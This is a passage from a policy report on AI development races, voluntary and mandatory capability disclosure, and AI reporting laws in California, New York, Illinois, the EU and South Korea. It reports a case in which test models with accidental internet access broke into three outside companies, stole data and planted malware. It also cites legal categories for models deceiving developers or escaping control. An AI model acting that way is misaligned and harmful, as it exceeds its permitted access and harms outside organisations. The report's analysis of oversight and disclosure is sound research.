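The danger grows if a state can cause a disaster without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's choices. Giving the loser more weight raises the risk in all three cases, because the loser is usually weaker and less careful, and because each state has less reason to prioritize safety when the other's carelessness could cause a disaster anyway. This version seems closer to AI development, since a developer that comes second still runs its models and sells access to them.

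Laggards also took risks in a laboratory race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that raised their risk of a setback. Early habits, responses to the opponent and fear of falling behind all contributed to the unsafe choices, which a general taste for risk did not explain by itself. But the setback hurt only the participant who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. People playing a short game also may not behave like a company's board. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people dislike falling behind enough to change their decisions than of how much risk a real laggard would take.

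### Watching a rival slow down

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its safety level once, so neither can respond to what the other does. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model rivals who can respond. In these models, information also lets each side check that the other is holding back.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, imagine two firms that can develop AI at any speed from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

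Whether firms keep to a safe pace depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the safe pace, *g*, is half of full speed, each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The paper summarizes the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual danger does. Below an effective hazard of 0.5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above 1.0, a safe pace is stable, and a race in which both always go at full speed is not. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both outcomes are possible, and each firm will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same.

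Hidden models make this cooperation harder. The paper adds a delay between building a model and releasing it, when the rival cannot see it. With a delay of six months and *g* at half of full speed, a firm that secretly raced would be three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival found out. The rival could then start racing too, but the lead would remain. Where cooperation depends on the threat of a race, it fails if the delay exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. They give the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

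Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a decisive one-shot race is most dangerous when firms are tied and can see each other's capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that same tie is the position from which firms can hold a safe pace together. The findings differ because of whether a firm can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. If it can, seeing that the rival is level and has slowed down is reassuring. If it has to choose before seeing what the rival does, it learns from the tie only how much it could gain by cutting corners a little.

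Faster information does not always make a race safer, but it can in the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where stopping is permanent and each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If that delay is usually long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind while it waited for its rival to notice. If the news is immediate and both firms are rational, both stop at or before a definite point.

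Faster news of a rival's decision to stop can prolong a race when each firm suspects that the other may never stop. Two firms might plan to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation because it shortens the wait. It also makes stopping first more attractive, since a willing rival will soon follow, but this benefit may become large enough only when the news is very fast. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Stopping together no longer works once the average delay in news falls below about 2.3 of the model's time units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56, so both firms race forever at delays between those values.

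That result is a reason for caution about partial transparency, but with the paper's numbers the reversal happens only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at roughly 7 to 12 percent. If the firms trust each other more than that, faster news moves them from a situation where stopping is possible to one where racing forever becomes less likely. If they trust each other less, they would not have stopped together even with slower news.

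### More rivals and partial disclosure

Emery-Xu and colleagues' result also depends on there being two players, fixed capabilities, and complete, truthful disclosure. AI competition meets none of these conditions, and most of the differences make openness look riskier.

Adding players makes close races more common. If capabilities fall evenly between 0 and 1.44, the average gap between the top two is 0.48 with two rivals and 0.24 with five. Disclosure would therefore reveal a close contest at the top more often. More competitors can also raise the risk even if what they know doesn't change. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to bring catastrophe when it arrives. Above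 a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Similarity between developers may also matter. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely related and being first brings an advantage. But they also find that a firm may wait to learn from its rival's experience with a risky product, an effect the other models leave out. A developer that hears a competitor is about to release a new kind of AI agent might then hold its own back for a few months to see what goes wrong. This caution could benefit society, though in their model firms may wait longer than would be best for them jointly.

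Emery-Xu and colleagues' model assumes that capabilities are fixed, so learning about a rival changes how carefully a state works but not how capable it is. An AI disclosure can change both. Rumors alone prompted OpenAI to start work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a published method would have given it more to work with. A leader that disclosed a wide gap might therefore help the laggard close it, turning the safe public race in the second row of the table into the dangerous one in the first. The risk is smaller if developers disclose how well a model performs but not how they achieved that performance.

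The model also assumes that both states learn the truth about each other at once. If an American law bound only American companies, their Chinese rivals would know the gap in capabilities, while the American companies would know only their own capabilities. None of the paper's three cases covers this arrangement, so its comparison of public and private information does not show whether the arrangement would be safer. The public case would match the rivals' actual knowledge even less closely if the disclosures were incomplete or false, or if the rival could not check them.

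The paper compares averages over all the gaps that might exist, but a government deciding on a disclosure rule faces a particular gap. It would want the gap to be public if it knew that the leader was far ahead, but might prefer rivals not to find out if it knew they were level. A rule that published only wide gaps would fail because rivals would soon work out that silence meant a close race. The averages still matter because the government has to choose a policy before it knows what the policy will reveal.

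### How decisive is AI competition?

Decisiveness, *m*, is therefore the most important unknown. In principle, researchers could estimate it by recording how often developers with a measured lead won. If developers with a lead of 0.2 won 55 percent of the time, *m* would be about 1, and if they won 77 percent of the time, *m* would be about 6, the point where private information becomes safer in the paper's main comparison.

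Doing this for AI is difficult for two reasons. First, a lead of 0.2 in the model means one-fifth of the performance that a developer would lose by going from no safety to complete safety, so researchers would need to know how much safety work slows a developer down, as well as how far apart the developers are. Second, they would have to decide what counts as winning. Developers compete to release the best AI model many times a year, but they may reach AGI only once, and the contests over releases may be a poor guide to the race to AGI.

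Many economic models assume that AI competition is decisive. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, treats the investment boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the rewards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model with three companies, assumes a prize share of 50 percent and presents its figures as a scenario rather than estimates. These assumptions may be reasonable, but agreement among models that share them is not evidence that AI competition is decisive.

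The best argument for low decisiveness is that rivals keep catching up. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, reports that open models consistently come close to the performance of the best models within months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's R1 both fit this pattern. If a developer that falls behind can soon compete again, a small lead does little to decide who wins, and developers have less reason to cut a safety test to protect it. On this view, capability disclosures would mostly help, because they would reassure developers who had overestimated their rivals and would do little harm when the race was close.

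The argument for high decisiveness is that the lead that matters is still to come. AI systems already help build their successors. If that help became strong enough, a developer a few months ahead could use its better models to widen the gap before anyone caught up. A decade in which rivals caught up quickly would then be weak evidence that they could do so in the last year of the race. Even oiip treats superiority in frontier models as a key factor in the struggle for global dominance, and expects rivals to keep closing the gap only "for now".

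Developers' behavior is another clue to how much small leads matter, because a developer has little reason to cut safety if they don't. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. That suggests its leaders thought falling behind would be a serious setback. But the change could also reflect a new view of the risks or of which precautions work, and even a purely competitive motive would show only what Anthropic believed about the race. In the models, a developer's choices depend on how decisive it thinks the race is, so exaggerated claims that the winner will take all could lead developers to take more risk.

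The answer could also change during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that early estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and governments were spending heavily and keeping the research secret. If AI follows the same course, capability disclosures are most likely to calm the race while nobody knows how to reach AGI, and most likely to lead developers to cut corners once several of them think they know how. Tracking whether leads between frontier developers shrink or grow as AI takes over more of their research would provide more reliable evidence. If a three-month lead regularly becomes a six-month lead, the case for keeping capabilities private in close races will be much stronger than it is while rivals regularly catch up.

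## What will a developer reveal by choice, and what changes when it must?

Each developer largely decides what its rivals learn. It may boast, publish test results, warn of a danger or say nothing, and its rivals know that it had a choice. The race models leave out this choice. They take what rivals know as given, and compare rivals who know each other's capabilities with rivals who don't. Economists worked out the basic theory of such choices in the early 1980s, with salesmen and company managers in mind. The theory explains when a rival should believe a claim and what it can infer from silence.

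### Talk, proof and silence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still convey information, but only imprecisely, and that it conveys less the more the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

Suppose a developer's progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Its rival wants to estimate it exactly, while the developer wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the estimate's distance from its own target. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. At most, the developer can credibly convey whether its progress is above or below 30, and the rival then guesses 65 or 15. A developer at exactly 30 would like the guess to be 40, which is equally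 far from both, so developers on either side of 30 gain nothing by lying. If the developer wanted to inflate the estimate by 25 points or more, it couldn't credibly convey even this much.

In some situations, cheap talk is never informative. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives two examples: when one side's gain is the other's loss, and when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. The second applies to a developer that wants its rivals to give up whether or not it is ahead, so those rivals should ignore its unsupported boasts. Real listeners sometimes believe such claims anyway. CIA analysts believed Khrushchev when he announced mass production of missiles, though he had reason to announce it whether or not it was true.

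When listeners can check a seller's claims, the seller may reveal everything by choice. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this unraveling, since each seller who speaks up makes silence look worse for the rest. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman facing a buyer of "extreme skepticism". By this reasoning, a law against lying would make disclosure requirements unnecessary.

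The unraveling result depends on conditions that AI developers often don't meet. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines listeners who don't know whether the speaker has any evidence, and finds that unraveling then breaks down. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run on an internal model, so silence about a test may mean that the model scored poorly or that the developer never ran the test. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader who sees five benchmark results chosen by a developer could sensibly assume the same about the results left out.

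Unraveling also stops when disclosure helps a competitor. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) describes a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, in which revealing good news to investors also reduces the firm's value, for example by informing competitors. The manager discloses only if the news is good enough to justify that cost. In a simplified version, a firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs 10. Firms worth more than 20 disclose, and investors value the silent ones at their average of 10. A firm worth exactly 20 gets 10 either way, because disclosing would reduce its value by 10. If the cost doubles, the cutoff rises to 40, and with no cost every firm discloses. Investors can't treat silence as proof of bad news, because a firm may also stay silent when its good news is not quite worth the cost of disclosing.

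In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, so the firms that stay silent are the weaker ones. A leading AI developer probably loses more than a trailing one when a rival learns of its progress, so the strongest developers could disclose the least.

### Ding's model of a safety warning

Ding models this possibility. A developer privately knows whether its tests have proved that its AI has a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how burdensome it would be to have a report validated by outsiders and to remove sensitive details. If it has proof, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves the danger but contains no information about the developer's progress. Defenders respond by patching software or tightening access, which makes an accident less likely.

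A rival developer also sees the warning, and either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit. Proof of danger makes rushing look riskier. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests the developer has a lead worth contesting. In Ding's numerical example, 20 percent of projects produce a dangerous finding. Among developers with such a finding, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those without one. After a warning, the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks the developer has a more than 60 percent chance of being advanced.

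Pursuit costs an advanced developer 3 units and a less advanced one 1 unit, because the advanced developer has more to lose. The cost of reporting is spread evenly between 0 and 12 units. Ding first sets the return to reporting at 4, which combines the developer's own benefit from a lower risk of accident with any outside reward. At that return, 18.18% of advanced developers with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28.28% of less advanced ones, and 60.61% of reports lead to pursuit. If reporting costs 3 units, a less advanced developer reports and an advanced one stays silent, even when they have the same evidence of danger.

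When the rival speeds up 60.61% of the time, neither side gains by changing its behavior. If the rival never sped up, both types of developer would report equally often, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would do better to speed up every time. If it always sped up, fewer advanced developers would report, only about 44 percent of warnings would come from them, and the rival would do better not to speed up. At 60.61%, exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced developers, and the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

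A developer that hides a dangerous finding is therefore more likely to be advanced (about 73 percent) than one that publishes it (about 60 percent). The rival can't exploit this, because it doesn't know which silent developers are hiding a finding. Most of them have found nothing, and only about 20 percent of all silent developers are advanced.

### Paying for warnings

A government that wants more warnings might reward them with money, legal protection or public credit. Ding's formulas give these results as the return rises:

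| Return to reporting | Advanced developers who report | Others who report | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.41% | 5.30% | 11.36% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (safest) | 11.25% | 17.50% | 37.50% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.33% | 50.00% | 100% | +0.077 |

The reporting rates cover only developers with a dangerous finding. The last column compares each case with a world without warnings, where the risk of an accident is 3.6 percent. The effects are small because warnings are rare. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism.

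A larger reward persuades more developers to report, including advanced ones. If the rival didn't respond, warnings would become stronger evidence of progress. The rival therefore speeds up more often, which deters just enough advanced developers to bring their share of warnings back to 60 percent. An official who checked the warnings would find more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of developers as before, and could easily miss that the rival was speeding up more often. If speeding up costs some rivals more than others, the share of advanced developers rises a little, but the number of warnings and how often rivals speed up still both increase.

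Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings in this model always make an accident less likely. The developer would suffer from an accident too, so it warns only if the defenders' response outweighs the danger from pursuit. With a reward, the developer may issue a warning that benefits it but reduces safety. With Ding's numbers, this happens once the return exceeds 4.95. Voluntary warnings can also reduce safety if the developer ignores harm to outsiders. For instance, a company might warn to protect its own customers while the rival's hurried model endangers other people.

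### A confidential channel

Ding then adds the option of reporting confidentially to defenders instead of publicly. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so where there is a real danger it lowers the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and the developer's return is 3.75 units instead of 4. An advanced developer therefore gains only 0.25 units more by going public than by reporting confidentially. It would lose 3 units if pursuit followed, so it is willing to go public only if pursuit follows no more than 0.25 / 3, or 8.33%, of public warnings.

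The rival's rate of pursuit falls from 60.61% to exactly that level, because at any higher rate every advanced developer would choose the confidential channel. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced developers, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. About two-thirds of the advanced developers that report still do so publicly. More developers report overall (31.25% of advanced ones and 32.64% of the others), and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

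Most of this improvement comes from making public warnings less provocative. The confidential channel does this by giving advanced developers an alternative to going public, and it works best when that alternative is nearly as good. If confidential reports lowered the risk by only 1 point, for example, pursuit would follow 16.7% of public warnings. Ding also assumes that rivals never see the confidential reports, although real ones can leak.

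### When reporting is compulsory

Ding considers what a rival would infer if developers had to publish every dangerous finding, but does not calculate the effect on accidents. The calculation below is this report's extension of Ding's example.

Under a public rule, the rival knows that 70 percent of developers with a dangerous finding are advanced, because none of them can stay silent. That is above its 60 percent threshold, so it speeds up after every report. When there is a real danger, pursuit adds 4 percentage points to the risk of an accident and the defenders' response removes 3. Dangerous findings occur in 20 percent of projects, so the average risk changes by

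0.2 × (4 − 3) = +0.2 percentage points

Under a confidential rule, the rival learns nothing and keeps to its schedule. If the reports reach all the same defenders, the change is

0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6 percentage points

A public rule therefore makes things worse in this example, even though voluntary public warnings made them slightly better. Under the voluntary system, many advanced developers stayed silent, which left the rival unsure enough to hold back after about two-fifths of warnings. Mandatory disclosure removes that doubt, but it also gives defenders almost five times as many findings to act on, which is why the confidential version does so well. If confidential reports reached fewer defenders, as in Ding's own example, the fall would be 0.4 points.

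The result for public reports reverses when a finding is weak evidence of progress. If only 50 percent of developers with a dangerous finding were advanced, the rival would keep to its schedule after a report, and compulsory public reporting would lower the risk by 0.6 points, as much as the confidential rule. A trick that makes many chatbots ignore their safeguards might be such a finding, since it may work on both old and new models. A model's ability to find thousands of unknown software flaws is much stronger evidence that its developer is ahead. In this example, compulsory public reporting is harmful if 61 percent of developers with a dangerous finding are advanced, but beneficial if 59 percent are. The change would be more gradual if there were several rivals with different thresholds.

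Public reporting also lowers the risk if defenders' response reduces it by more than pursuit raises it, regardless of what the reports reveal about progress. If that response removed 5 points of risk instead of 3, the public rule would lower the average risk by 0.2 points even if pursuit followed every report. Public reporting is therefore better suited to a flaw that a software company can patch in a day than to a danger nobody can defend against.

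These calculations assume that developers keep looking for dangers once they have to report them. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006) explains why they might not. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms already know, but firms investigate more under a voluntary rule because they can keep bad results to themselves. The loss of knowledge can be large enough to make the voluntary rule better for society. The problem disappears in the model if firms must pay for any harm their products cause, even when they took reasonable care (strict liability), because they then no longer mind revealing the risk.

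Going by Ding's numbers, a confidential reporting rule would remain safer than the voluntary system even if developers investigated less, as long as they still found at least 40 percent of the dangers they would have found otherwise. With the narrower reach, compulsory reporting lowers the risk by 0.4 points, while the voluntary system with both channels lowers it by 0.159. AI developers also have more reason than the makers of most products to keep testing, because a test that reveals a dangerous skill often reveals a valuable one. Some AI laws already require confidential reports, though they differ in what they cover.

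### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement that Ding uses as an example, that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Organizations with access to the model included a group of large technology companies and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

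Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's warning because developers had already patched the flaws it described as examples. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that it could later prove what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and judged the model a step up from earlier ones, in a summary that appears in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the announcement as unsupported, even if Sam Altman was right that Anthropic was also marketing.

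Anthropic announced its model's progress as well as its danger, so rivals did not have to infer one from the other. It wrote that the model had the highest scores of any yet developed on a range of coding tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6 percent for Anthropic's previous best model. Ding's model omits such direct statements by design. Anthropic also could not help defenders while keeping the AI model itself from every competitor. Google, which develops the rival Gemini models, was a launch partner because the world also depends on its software. The organizations best placed to fix a flaw may be the same competitors that a confidential channel is meant to exclude.

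The announcement does not show that safety warnings cause pursuit. OpenAI widened access to its own cybersecurity tools soon afterwards, but giving defenders more access is different from rushing a more capable model. Ding writes that a researcher would have to compare a rival's actions with the schedule it had before the warning, and developers do not publish those schedules. The case also doesn't show that the warning made the world safer on balance. In a model without outside rewards, a developer's willingness to speak would be evidence of a net safety benefit, but Anthropic gained publicity and potential customers from the announcement.

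### The Navier–Stokes rumor

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence that news of progress can change a rival's plans, because OpenAI has described its decision to start. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company writes that it heard rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. Almost at once, it started work on all the open ones with a new internal model. When its agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, it moved resources to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents found the solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the effort began. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars and quotes Altman's explanation: "We were curious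 if ours could do it too."

The rumor concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and it overstated what they had done. When OpenAI contacted them after finishing its own proof, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. By OpenAI's account, a false belief about a rival's progress helped set off a large project within days. This is the best-documented case so far of an AI developer misjudging a competitor's progress.

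The rumor's importance is less certain. OpenAI says that the rumor helped start its project, but that a sudden improvement in its internal model did too. It had been training that model since August 28 and might soon have tried it on hard mathematics anyway. Buckmaster, according to Scientific American, believes that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after hearing of the pair's work. OpenAI denies having seen any of that work before its release.

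Neither account shows that the rumor made AI development less safe. OpenAI says it kept the same monitoring and isolation that it uses for all its frontier evaluations, and nobody has shown that it shortened a safety test or brought forward a release. It tried a model it was already training on a mathematics problem, which is a much smaller step than starting the next training run early. The rumor also didn't warn of any danger. In Ding's example, a rival that knows there is no dangerous finding speeds up once it thinks the chance of a contestable lead is 30 percent, whereas after a warning the threshold is 60 percent. OpenAI's quick response to a rumor about mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a proven hazard.

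Ding's model also leaves out rumors, so a developer that stays silent or reports confidentially gives its rival no direct news of its progress. But a distorted version of Alpöge and Buckmaster's results reached OpenAI although they had published nothing. An accurate statement from them could have corrected it, though a true report of the Euler result might have made OpenAI just as curious. A rule requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities would not have covered an unpublished mathematical proof.

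## What must AI developers report, and what have they only promised?

Most existing reporting rules for AI cover incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, or procedures, such as how the developer tests for danger. A duty to report capabilities would cover what a model can do, even when nothing has gone wrong. A rival could read a full account of Halden's safety procedures and accidents and still not know whether Halden was ahead.

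Only one of three American state laws, California's, is in force in December 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union and South Korea also have laws in force. Under all five laws, whether a model faces the main safety duties depends largely on how many calculations the developer used to train it. The usual threshold is 10^26 calculations.

| Law | Who it covers | What the public sees | What only officials see | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest penalty |
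|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 1, 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of risks from internal models, usually quarterly; incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
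| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same | Same, plus a register of large developers | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Same | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | General-purpose models; notification and incident duties apply to those presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10^25 operations | Summary of training content; list of covered models | Notice of a covered model; technical documentation on request; incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
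| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 22, 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | Nothing about capability | Results of risk management | No fixed deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### California's SB 53

California's legislature wrote in the preamble to SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that public trust would benefit from greater awareness of frontier AI capabilities, but the duties that follow concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

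A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits these risks, and must follow it. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for calling a model dangerous. If Halden places its new model below "level 3" and a competitor places its own below "high", nobody can tell from the labels which model is more capable.

The framework could still help a rival that wants to slow down. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can keep to a safe pace more easily when each can see whether the other is doing the same. If Halden lowered its standards, competitors would see the published change, but they might see it a month late and would not learn from it how fast Halden was working.

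Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. Most of what it must contain is information a customer would want, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests, capabilities and risks.

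The summaries that SB 53 requires developers to publish are the closest thing to compulsory public capability data in American law. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a developer has to test what the model knows about weapons, so the published summary reveals something about that knowledge. But SB 53 does not require developers to publish test scores, the computing power used to get them, or how they elicited the model's abilities. Developers also do not have to disclose that a model is far ahead in mathematics or chip design.

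The report is due when the developer deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to outsiders for use. Rivals can often buy access to a new model on the day of its release and run their own tests, so they learn less from a report published at the same time. A restricted release in which selected organizations use the model on their own software, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, also appears to count as deployment, because the law exempts only access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A published risk assessment would then be much more useful to competitors without access.

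### Internal models and incidents

SB 53 does not require a public report on a model that stays inside the company. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must let only staff who need the information see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

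*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If a developer files quarterly, or every 13 weeks, and starts using a model at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a filing date falls within the first six weeks is 6/13, or about 46 percent. Officials would therefore often learn of such a model no earlier than the public.

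SB 53's duty to report incidents covers only four categories of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

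SB 53's reporting requirement leaves out a lot, as events in 2026 showed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records and found that a contractor's mistake had given models under test access to the internet, and that months earlier the models had broken into three outside companies. The models took data from one company and left malware at another. Unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous, neither case easily fits the law's definition of a reportable incident. Anthropic also hadn't noticed the break-ins at the time, and the law's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident. The public found out because Anthropic chose to review its records and disclose what it found.

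The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, barely enough to count as large. The legislature had considered a maximum of $10 million. Only large developers face this penalty, so a smaller frontier developer that published no report would break the law without risking the fine.

### New York and Illinois

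New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally differed considerably from California's SB 53. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the two. The public reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) nearly match California's, but are slightly stricter in requiring frameworks to explain "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

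New York's and California's reporting rules differ more. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Developers must also summarize internal risks every quarter unless the state office agrees to a different schedule, while in California they need only give notice of the change. New York's office may share those summaries with other government bodies. California's law explicitly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' complaints, but it does not list the summaries.

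Large developers must also register with New York, which opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no description of its models, and sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the state's office may consider further reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. New York could therefore move towards capability reporting without passing another law, although a developer might argue in court that the legislature never meant to allow that.

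Illinois added the most to California's model. Large developers there must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The stated purpose, in the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went to the second chamber, is "to facilitate verification of model claims". A common format would make developers' reports easier to compare, but their tests and thresholds could still differ.

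From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor may read unredacted documents, under security rules that the developer sets, and must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. An auditor at Halden would check whether the company had run the tests it promised in its framework. The auditor would not have to repeat those tests or compare the results with a competitor's.

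Assessments of the three laws mostly concern their value for safety, and a law could meet all their standards without reducing competitive misperception. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), presents SB 53 as a way for governments to collect evidence before they decide on stronger rules. It notes that California still has to settle which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

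### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires more capability data than any of the state laws, but nearly all of it goes only to officials. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. That can happen during training, so the Commission may hear of a large model well before its release. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

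Developers must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request under the EU's AI Act. It includes the computing power and time used in training, the evaluation methods and the results. For models posing systemic risk, it also describes adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. This is nearly all the data a rival would need to interpret a capability claim, but the Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

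The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove in another way that it does.

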